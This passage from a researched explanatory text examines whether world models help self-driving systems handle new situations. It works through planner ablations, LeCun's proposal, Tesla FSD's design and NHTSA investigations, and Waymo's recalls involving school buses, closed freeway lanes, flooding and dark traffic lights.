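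*DriveFuture* (2026) includes an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. On a benchmark of difficult real scenes, the planner scored 30.9 without any training on the future. Adding a task like LAW's, in which the network has to match future features, raised the score to 32.1. Using the predicted future as an input to planning raised it to 34.6, so predicting the future helped more when the planner could use the prediction.

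The design of that link matters a great deal. *Learning Multiple Probabilistic Decisions from Latent World Model in Autonomous Driving*, a 2024 paper on the planner LatentDriver, reports that the version that used its world model for decisions in the simplest way scored lowest in the ablation. The paper attributes this to "self-delusion", which LatentDriver avoids by giving the world model estimated actions during training. This may resemble the dashboard lamp problem. Yang, Lu and colleagues, who developed the planner WorldRFT, make the related argument that training a network to reconstruct scenes mixes up perception with planning, and so produces features that are not the best for choosing a path.

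None of this shows that the extra prediction task helps a car adapt. LAW might have done even worse in Singapore without that task, but the Boston and Singapore study did not test this because it varied the image encoder instead.

### Choosing an action by its predicted results

The third use comes closest to what people usually mean by planning. Sun, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a system called RaWMPC that runs its world model while it drives. One network proposes ten sequences of steering, acceleration and braking. For each sequence, the world model predicts the next ten steps, including the car's speed and position and the risk of collisions and traffic violations. The car then follows the sequence with the lowest cost:

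cost = Σ_k η_k × (−progress_k + Σ_j λ_j × risk_jk).

Here *k* counts the steps and *j* the types of violation. The weight λ is 10 for leaving the lane, 15 for disobeying a traffic sign and 30 for a collision. The factor η falls from 1 to 1/8 because predictions further ahead are less certain. Suppose that in the first step driving on gains 2 metres with a 20% risk of collision, and braking gains half a metre with a 1% risk. The total is −2 + 30 × 0.2 = 4 for driving on and −0.5 + 30 × 0.01 = −0.2 for braking. The car chooses the action with the lower total, so it brakes.

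A world model can't learn to predict crashes from recordings of careful drivers. RaWMPC therefore trains in a simulator, where it sometimes deliberately chooses actions that it predicts will go badly. The network that proposes actions also learns from the world model, by training to reproduce the best-scoring of 50 random action sequences and to stay away from the five worst-scoring ones. The system never copies a human driver's actions.

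On Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, RaWMPC had a driving score of 88.3, slightly higher than the 86.8 of HiP-AD, the best imitation-trained system in the comparison. Those scenarios were of familiar kinds, so a second experiment is more relevant to new situations. Sun, Xue and colleagues trained four systems either in sunshine and rain or in sunshine only, and tested all of them in rain. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the published driving scores.

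| System | Role of the world model | Trained with rain | Trained without rain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | None | 51.7 | 33.5 | −35.2% |
| LAW | Extra training task | 34.5 | 23.6 | −31.7% |
| WoTE | Rates possible paths while driving | 36.5 | 28.7 | −21.6% |
| RaWMPC | Rates possible actions while driving | 53.7 | 41.4 | −22.9% |

The two systems that use a world model to choose between options lost the least. Practice with crashes can't explain WoTE's result, because WoTE learned by imitation. But the comparison covers only four systems, and they differ in many other ways. The pattern is also less clear in the success rates, where WoTE lost about a third of its successes, much like SimLingo. No system completed more than 15% of the rainy routes successfully, even after training in rain.

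RaWMPC's design would make a changed rule unusually easy to test. The world model already predicts the car's speed, so an engineer could add a cost for driving faster than 30 km/h on streets with no centre line and no speed sign, without retraining the world model. This corresponds to changing *V* in the formula for goal-directed rats while leaving *P* alone. The car would still need to recognise which streets the rule covers. The network that proposes actions also learned under the old costs, so it might give the planner ten sequences that are all too fast. Habit would then limit the planner's choices even though the planner used the new rule.

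### LeCun's case for a separate model

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Yann LeCun made the best-known case for building world models explicitly. He starts by observing that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. A machine that learns by trial and error might need thousands of attempts to discover that taking a bend too fast makes the car skid. But the teenager already knows roughly how heavy objects move, and can predict the skid without trying it.

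LeCun therefore proposes a machine with a separate world model, a module that rates predicted outcomes, and a planner that searches for the actions with the best rating. The world model should predict abstract features and ignore details such as the movement of every leaf. The machine would plan this way when a task is new, and practice would gradually turn the results into a fast, reactive policy. This is close to Dreyfus's account, in which people deliberate while they are learning or when their usual responses fail, and experts mostly just respond. LeCun and Dreyfus disagree mainly about whether deliberation requires an inner model.

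The usual reply is that large networks will develop world models anyway if they are trained on enough varied data. Richens and Everitt cite a network that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal record of the board. When researchers altered this record, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards unlike any in its training. The predictions that Jeon and colleagues decoded are a weaker example from driving, because they often came too late.

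Both sides can use the second theorem. Richens and colleagues side with LeCun, arguing that if a capable agent must learn a world model anyway, engineers may as well work on the model directly. But the theorem also suggests that training on a wide enough range of goals would produce the same information without a separate module. It does not show which approach needs less data, and LeCun's argument about the teenager depends on that comparison.

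The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. In LeCun's design, engineers decide that there will be a world model, but training determines what it contains, so its representations are still implicit. The comma.ai simulator is also a separate world model that learned from a large collection of video. A separate module helps in practice because engineers can compare its predictions with what happened, and can change how the system scores outcomes without changing the predictions. If the world model is implicit in a larger network, they must first find it and then hope that the rest of the network uses it.

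### Does a world model help when something is new?

A convincing experiment would test one system with its world model switched on and off, in both familiar and changed scenes. If the world model helps with novelty, switching it off should reduce performance more in the changed scenes. None of the driving experiments above does this. *DriveFuture* has a proper ablation, but its difficult scenes have no familiar counterparts. The rain experiment has a real change in conditions, but it compares whole systems. The comma.ai tests compare training methods, and the older simulator did just as well.

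Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) aim at adaptation more directly. In *Ego-Dynamics-Augmented World Model for Autonomous Driving with Zero-Shot Cross-Chassis Adaptation*, they combine a world model with information about how the car itself moves, so that a policy can transfer to a different chassis without retraining. A world model ought to help here, because a new chassis changes the effect of each action. It may help less with a new traffic rule, which can leave the physics unchanged.

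The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run with RaWMPC and Fail2Drive. Researchers could run RaWMPC on Fail2Drive's paired routes twice, once as designed and once without predictions, with the car following the first action sequence proposed. They could then add the 30 km/h penalty and repeat the test on an empty street. If only the version with predictions slowed down, that would be good evidence that a world model can help a car act on a new rule, although the rule would still have come from the engineer who wrote the penalty.

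## Tesla's Full Self-Driving on public roads

Tesla's supervised system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), is in everyday use on public roads, whereas most of the systems described so far have been tested only in simulators or against recordings. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that about 3.2 million Teslas in the country have it. Tesla also runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. Outside researchers can't run the software on paired routes or edit its internal activity, so the evidence comes from company talks, regulators' files and crash reports.

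### From eight cameras to two numbers

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, gave the fullest public account of the design in an October 2025 conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. A single network receives images from seven or eight cameras, the route, and the car's speed and other measurements of its motion. It outputs the next steering and acceleration. Elluswamy estimated that 30 seconds of this input would be about two billion tokens, and the output about two. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a later post in which Elluswamy also listed navigation maps as an input and said that training adjusts the whole network, from the controls back to the sensors.

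Tesla used to build its software in separate parts, which Elluswamy said was much easier to debug. But engineers struggled to write down what people want from a driver. For example, a car may have to enter the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. That is sensible when the lane is visibly empty, but it is hard to quantify how bad a splash is and weigh it against the risk of changing lanes. A network can learn this trade-off from human driving. Elluswamy also said that the interface between perception and planning loses information, such as how uncertain a detection was.

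Tesla's cars produce the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, far more than the company can store. It therefore selects recordings using explicit triggers, small networks that look for particular scenarios, and comparisons between what the model predicted and what happened. Part of the aim is to keep the model from relying on accidental clues like the dashboard light, which are plentiful when it has to predict two numbers from two billion. The selection also makes it harder to tell which situations are new to the network. It may have trained on many recordings of cars spinning across a highway, an event that is new to almost every driver who encounters it.

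Tesla has also trained a simulator that generates all eight camera views from past images and the car's actions. Engineers can use it to replay an old failure with newer software. In one example, an earlier version passed close to a pedestrian, and the newer one began to move over as soon as the pedestrian appeared from behind a car. Engineers can also make one vehicle cut across the road while everything else stays the same. Elluswamy suggested letting the network learn by trial and error in this simulator, but did not say how much of FSD's training works that way.

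### Does FSD drive without representing objects?

Elluswamy said the network is "no longer doing explicit perception" of vehicles or road boundaries. But engineers can prompt the same network to predict 3D occupancy (which parts of the surrounding space are filled), objects, traffic lights and signs. It can also generate plain-language descriptions of the scene and explanations of its decisions. Tesla uses these outputs for debugging, and Elluswamy said they can help the network predict the right controls.

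So FSD works without explicit representations only in the sense that it does not have to turn camera images into an object list before it controls the car. A network that can output the positions of vehicles must contain that information somewhere. But these outputs resemble built-in probes and share their weakness, because the steering may not depend on the information they contain. In Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to continue at full speed. The sentences FSD generates are even weaker evidence of what determines its steering, because some vision-language-action models produce explanations that are only loosely connected to the paths they plan.

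Elluswamy's best example of understanding is a video of a highway crash. When a car ahead began to spin, the Tesla braked at about 4 m/s² (14 km/h every second) before the other car hit the barrier and bounced back towards the Tesla's lane. Elluswamy concluded that the network had predicted the bounce. It may instead have learned to brake hard for any car travelling sideways. Tesla could test this by simulating the same spin beside an open field instead of a barrier, where a network that predicted bounces should brake less.

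FSD probably has implicit representations of vehicles and pedestrians that guide its driving, since it would be hard to drive so far in city traffic without them. Tesla has not published an experiment that shows this. Still, a system with these outputs is a poor example of driving without representing objects, and its failures can't simply be blamed on a lack of object representations.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

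On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, into FSD's breaches of traffic law. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.88 million vehicles. It counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. The reports fall into these groups:

| Alleged behaviour | Tesla's crash reports | Complaints | Media reports |
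|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

NHTSA warns against adding these figures up, because some complaints describe several failures. Four of the six red-light crashes injured someone, and in at least some cases the car had apparently stopped completely before driving into the junction.

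By December 2025 the number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62, according to *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (NHTSA, 2025), a list of questions for Tesla. NHTSA later gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to answer part of the request, according to a memo (NHTSA, 2026). As of early December 2026, the agency appears to have neither closed the evaluation nor upgraded it.

These numbers can't show how often FSD runs red lights, because they don't include the distance driven, which NHTSA asked Tesla to supply. They also have little bearing on the argument about new situations, because red lights are among the most familiar things on the road and the rule for them has not changed. A network that sometimes runs them is failing at routine driving, regardless of how it would handle a new rule.

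Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, so something about the place may have caused them. If its traffic lights hang in an odd position, the junction might count as a new combination of familiar things, but NHTSA does not describe the layout. The agency understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. Tesla could have used new recordings or corrected the map, and only the map correction would resemble giving the car a rule.

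A fatal crash in New Jersey in July 2025 also happened in a familiar situation. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched a police account to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA. Tesla listed its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" but redacted three fields. The label covers both FSD and Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, so the crash may not have involved FSD.

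### Glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into what FSD's cameras can see, and on 18 March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents that may be related. FSD's software should detect when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it warned the driver only immediately before impact or not at all.

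Tesla told NHTSA that an update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It also described gaps in its data, which NHTSA thinks could have led to under-reporting. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, NHTSA calls glare, fog and airborne dust relatively common and asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021.

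Most of this investigation concerns sensors and warnings rather than the lack of a rule. If glare hides the car ahead, a rule about keeping a safe distance won't help, and an explicit object list would have no entry for the car. The further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's answers are more relevant, because in them FSD either "lost track of or never detected" a vehicle in its path. A car that FSD has detected and then lost in the glare is much like the pedestrian who walks behind a van, so a network that kept an internal stand-in for it could still slow down. But NHTSA doesn't say how many of the vehicles FSD had detected first.

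NHTSA also asked Tesla to justify its advertising. Tesla had posted that its fleet covers half a million miles every three and a half minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to "whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". More recordings make it more likely that the training data includes something similar to the next strange scene, but they can't guarantee this for every scene, and they don't help when the law changes.

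### An allegation about school zones

On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents and no crashes. The petitioner supplied three videos. NHTSA is still reviewing the allegation and has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026).

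If Teslas do speed in school zones, as alleged, that would be more relevant than the red lights, because the right speed on the same street depends on the time of day. The team in Queensland saw supervised Teslas struggle with similar limits. But school zones are common in the United States and their rules are old, so the training data must have included many of them. The network may have copied human drivers who speed there, or missed the sign or flashing light that marks the zone as active. The videos might show that a car was speeding, but not which of these was the reason.

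### A closed freeway and an overturned truck

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. Police had closed four lanes with flares and cones after an earlier fatal crash. CBS News reported in *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* that the Tesla entered at freeway speed and seriously injured two officers. The 22-year-old driver told police he had been asleep with FSD on.

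That statement is the main evidence that FSD was driving. Digital Trends (2026) notes that investigators had not confirmed it independently, and neither the police nor Tesla appears to have published the car's logs since. EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* (2026) reports that the brakes seem to have come on one or two seconds before the impact. The driver may have woken and braked, or the car may have braked by itself.

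If FSD was driving, the crash fits the argument better than a red-light violation does, because the flares and cones had closed an ordinary lane. A system with a strong tendency to follow clear lanes might keep going. But it might also have failed to detect the cones at night, or detected them too late to stop. The situation was not new to Tesla, either. In 2021, NHTSA began investigating crashes between Teslas on Autopilot and stopped emergency vehicles, and several of those scenes also had flares or cones.

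On 31 May 2026, a Model 3 in Florida hit the underside of an overturned truck that lay across two lanes of Interstate 75, as UA.News reported in *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed* (2026). The crash killed two of the Tesla's passengers and a man who had stopped to help. A network trained mostly on trucks seen from behind might fail to treat the underside of one as an obstacle, though an attentive human might also have hit this truck. Tesla again reported its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged", but withheld the software version and the description of the crash. The public therefore can't tell whether FSD or Autopilot was on, or whether the car had detected the truck.

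### The driverless service

Tesla has strong evidence that its cars drive competently in routine situations. Its robotaxis began driving in Texas without a safety monitor in January 2026, and in September it opened rides to the public in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. With no driver to correct them, these cars must handle ordinary traffic themselves, apart from any help from remote staff.

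The service has grown quickly. The Texas register of driverless vehicles listed 42 Teslas in late May, according to *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (Teslarati, 2026). By 17 November it listed 1,507, compared with 1,321 for Waymo (Teslarati, *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*, 2026). A registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers, however. Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but that figure may include supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Counts of miles driven without a safety monitor are clearer but smaller. Tesla announced in early September that it had passed one million such miles (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026). Its first safety report on the service, cited by Teslarati, lists 608,130 in Dallas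 by 18 October and more than that in Austin, for a combined total of over 1.2 million.

In July, Elluswamy told investors that the cars had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", as Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Tesla decides what is notable, but even a perfect record over that distance would allow for a fairly high rate. If incidents happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *m* miles is

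e^(−*rm*).

If incidents occur at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without one falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3. With *m* = 380,000, a fleet that averaged one incident every 127,000 miles would still have a 5% chance of having none. Deaths are harder to assess because Americans drive very roughly 85 million miles for each road death. A fleet as deadly as the average driver would have an 89% chance of covering 10 million miles without killing anyone.

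The Cybercab's early crashes look minor. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) reports that Tesla filed eight crash reports in the first two months of public service. Four crashes involved driverless cars in Austin, all at under 5 mph and without injuries. The other four involved test cars with a supervising driver, including one at 53 mph in Philadelphia. Tesla redacted the descriptions of those four.

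Tesla advertises that supervised FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous critic, disputes this in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. Motorhead counts 414 crashes with airbag deployments off the highway in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% in a year, and 536 on highways, up 160%. These increases partly reflect more driving, and a growing share of it in cities. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles, but both sides' comparisons depend heavily on which crashes and roads they include. Motorhead also found that five of the robotaxi crash reports involved remote operators, so some of the driverless service's performance, good or bad, may be due to people.

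The driverless miles are good evidence that an end-to-end system can handle routine traffic. They are weaker evidence that it can handle new situations, because Tesla chooses where and when the cars run and doesn't publish how they performed in unusual scenes.

### What supervision and secrecy hide

With a human at the wheel, a crash usually requires two failures:

crashes per million miles = dangerous errors per million miles × share that the driver fails to correct.

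If a system makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and drivers miss 1% of them, it has one crash per million miles. A system that makes only 10 errors has the same crash rate if drivers miss 10% of them. The crash rate may therefore stay the same or even rise if the software improves but drivers pay less attention. Supervision probably also keeps many unusual scenes out of the record, since a careful driver who sees flares ahead will take over before anyone learns what FSD would have done.

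Drivers can cause crashes too. In July 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver of a Tesla that hit a house in Texas and killed a woman had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* calls the system Autopilot, while Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, calls it FSD. Tesla must report a crash if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a report that lists the system as "engaged" does not mean that the software caused the crash.

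NHTSA's December 2025 questions to Tesla could resolve some of this. For each crash, the agency asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including what FSD took each light, sign and marking to be, whether that was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. Such a log could show whether a car mistook red for green or registered the red light and planned to go anyway. However, Tesla would probably have to use the network's auxiliary outputs to determine what FSD took each light, sign and marking to be. If the steering doesn't depend on those outputs, the log could list a red light that didn't affect the driving.

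## Waymo's recalls: school buses, closed lanes and police officers

Outsiders can rarely find out why a Tesla breaks a traffic law. Waymo's failures are better documented because the company has recalled its software several times since 2024 and must describe the defect to NHTSA each time.

The early recalls mostly concerned how the cars handled objects. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* lists a recall of 444 cars in February 2024, after the software wrongly predicted how a towed vehicle would move, and another of more than 670 after a car hit a utility pole in Phoenix. A third recall covered 1,212 cars after 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles. Since late 2025, most recalls have concerned rules about when to stay stopped, which lanes are closed and whose signals to obey.

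Waymo's cars use detailed maps and check their planned paths against traffic law, so they have much of what the argument says an imitation-trained car lacks. The argument concludes that flexible behaviour needs representation and rule-following, but it leaves open whether they are enough. A car that has them can still go wrong in at least three ways:

- It fails to recognise something, such as a closure sign.
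- It recognises something and then loses track of it.
- It has all the relevant facts but ranks two rules in the wrong order.

### Large learned models and a separate check

Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo described the company's design in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). The cars use lidar, a laser scanner, to measure shapes, cameras to read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar to track speeds even through heavy rain, fog or dust. They also use a map, which leaves the car's computer more capacity for whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

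Thirumalai argues that separate programs for jobs such as detecting pedestrians or noticing a green light become impossible to maintain at scale. Waymo now uses fewer, larger models, which learn from data what is relevant. But it does not let them drive unchecked, because it is hard to see how a pure end-to-end system makes its decisions. A separate "validation layer" checks every path they propose against physical limits and traffic laws:

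> sensors and map → large learned models → proposed path → validation layer → path of the car

Waymo's layer is similar to the rule-based checks in *AutoAgent0* and in the experiments of Jain and colleagues, but it is partly learned. Thirumalai calls it AI-based and says it draws on reinforcement learning. Like Jain's checks, it depends on having the right facts, since it can reject a path into a closed lane only if it has information that the lane is closed.

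Waymo also uses vision-language models for scenes that need interpretation. Thirumalai's example is a police officer giving hand signals at a collision, similar to what led to one of the November recalls. The account describes the design as of August 2026, so some of these parts may not have been in the cars that passed school buses a year earlier.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

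American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign on its side, has swung out. They must stay stopped until the signals end. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Austin's school district had documented 19 more cases, including one in which a student was still in the road.

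Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December. It gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer fills in. The failure went like this:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its signals on.
2. The software predicted what the bus and other road users were about to do.
3. From this it concluded that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
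4. A feature designed to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of such vehicles made the car drive on, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out.

The feature already existed and had not caused this problem before a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its arm. In October, engineers noticed that the cars were passing more school buses than before, and found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated every car so that staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way.

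Waymo had ranked two sensible rules in the wrong order. One keeps buses from having to wait behind a hesitant robotaxi, and the other keeps cars from driving past children who are boarding. GPT-5 pro had similar trouble with conflicting rules in DriveCombo, but those were real rules of the road, while Waymo's conflict may have come from a wrong prediction. A school bus with its stop arm out is not trying to leave, so a car that waits for it is usually not impeding it. With a better prediction, the two rules would seldom have conflicted. Waymo's new ranking should produce the right action even when the prediction is wrong.

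Only the software changed between August and September, not the buses, their signals or the law, so the failure is little evidence of how the cars cope with new situations on the road. It does show that in systems that combine explicit rules with learned predictions, engineers can stop a rule from working without changing it, because the rule depends on every part that supplies it with facts. If Waymo had installed the validation layer by then, and the layer included the school-bus law, it should have caught the mistake.

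Explicit structure also helped engineers find the faulty interaction within weeks and change the order of priority. A pure end-to-end network has no such order to edit, so correcting it would probably have required new recordings or further training.

The faulty ranking may not have been the only cause. Waymo linked it to 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, but the district had counted 19 violations. At least five of those violations came after Waymo told the district it had issued a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

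### A wrong answer from Michigan

Waymo's driverless cars can ask for remote assistance, in which a distant person gives the car information or advice but does not steer it. On 12 January 2026, about two months after the software fix, remote assistance contributed to another violation in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

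Just before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students on a street with two lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo continued past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and there was no crash.

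This time the failure was in recognition, not in how the car ranked its rules. The car had stopped and sent a question about the one fact that determined whether the rule applied. A person answered it wrongly, and the car followed the answer. Kirsh listed following advice among the things that purely reactive robots could not do, so such a robot could not have made this mistake.

A better design might have given the answer less weight. Suppose that the car's own sensors put the chance of active signals at 90%, and that assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

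(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%.

These numbers are invented, but many others would lead to the same conclusion. Even if an assistant is nearly always right, the remaining chance of error can be too high to justify driving past a school bus to save half a minute. The car could have asked a second person or waited until the bus retracted its arms.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, so a network that copied the drivers on this street would have learned to pass school buses. The Waymo stopped before any of the others, so in this instance it was not simply copying the surrounding traffic.

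### Did the school-bus fix work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether a recall had solved the problem. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

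The fix could have made incidents less frequent even if most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, whereas almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If the cars had 20 incidents a month before the fix and 5 a month afterwards, two months of the old software would produce 40 incidents and ten school months of the new software would produce 50.

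Waymo's reply also leaves some doubt, because a car is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it and somebody pursues the case, and schools are closed for much of the summer. Even so, if the wrong ranking had been the only cause, the violations should have stopped in November 2025. The January case shows one way they could continue after the ranking was right.

### Cones that close a lane

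Closing a freeway lane changes the rules in a small way. The road surface and lane markings are the same as the day before, but driving in the lane is now illegal. Unlike on Japan's back streets, though, signs and cones mark the change on the spot.

In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to act on that notice, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, they drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. One passenger, Elliot Slade, saw construction signs, flashing lights and distant police, and said the car "sped up" (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

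Waymo says the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs. It says the Bay Area cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car that swerves into a closed lane to avoid something in its own lane has ranked a rule about hazards above a rule about closures. That can be right, for example if the closed lane is empty and a lorry is about to hit the car from behind, but it is wrong if the hazard is minor and people are working in the closed lane.

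Cones are easy to misread because they are both objects and signs. A car that represents each cone only as an obstacle can drive between two of them. To stay out of the closed lane, it must also represent the row as a boundary. PlanT's failures at construction sites in Fail2Drive were similar. Its object list contained the right objects but did not specify what they meant for the route.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after both the Phoenix and the Bay Area incidents and recalled 3,871 cars. New software improved recognition of construction zones, gave these zones more priority over other hazards, and slowed cars that might be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made more remote assistance available. It resumed freeway service on 25 June.

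Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. Waymo had already described its validation layer by then, so a system with that layer still let cars into closed lanes. A probable reason is that the layer had no information that the lanes were closed, but Waymo has not explained the incidents.

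On 6 November a Waymo also tried to pass a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, often so that somebody can clear an accident or debris ahead. The Waymo briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked its way. It may have detected the police cars as slow vehicles but failed to recognise that together they were signalling traffic to stay behind them.

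In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Mack Hogan recalls moving to California and being confused by a first traffic break. Hogan still slowed down and stayed behind the police officer, reasoning that someone swerving with lights flashing probably didn't want to be overtaken. This is awkward for premise 3, which holds that people adapt because they represent the rule, since Hogan did not know the rule. A rough idea of what the officer wanted was enough, though that idea is still a representation of a person's purpose.

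California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety (The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets. On 19 November it recalled 4,488 vehicles over how they handle closed lanes, but it had not yet finished a remedy.

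### Deep water and dark traffic lights

The clearest case of a car recognising a danger and still doing the wrong thing happened on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on.

The car therefore detected the water and kept track of it. Waymo's explanation doesn't mention a second traffic rule, so the closest of the three descriptions is that the car wrongly ranked making progress above staying out of deep water. Slowing down is a good compromise when a car might have to stop for a pedestrian, because it gains time. It helps much less if the car then enters the water anyway, because deep water is still dangerous at 15 mph.

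Tesla's Elluswamy used the example of a large puddle to argue that such trade-offs are too hard to write down and that a network should learn them from people. The flood supports the first claim, because Waymo's software weighed the risks badly. But recordings of human drivers may not show the right decision either. People also drive into floods, and careful drivers who turn back early leave few examples of how to decide once a car reaches the water.

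As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood, but did not change how the cars react to water. Its cars still entered flooded streets, so Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May, CBS News reported.

Waymo's cars had almost the opposite problem during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, stopping when they should have kept going. According to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, they stalled at dark traffic lights, blocking streets, and one held up an emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo shut down the service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

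California law requires drivers to treat a junction as an all-way stop when its traffic light has no power. Waymo said after the blackout that its cars do this but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm, and that the blackout caused a surge of requests and delays in answering them. So the blackout does not fit any of the three descriptions well. The system had the rule and the cars applied it at many junctions, but the remote assistants could not keep up with the requests for confirmation.

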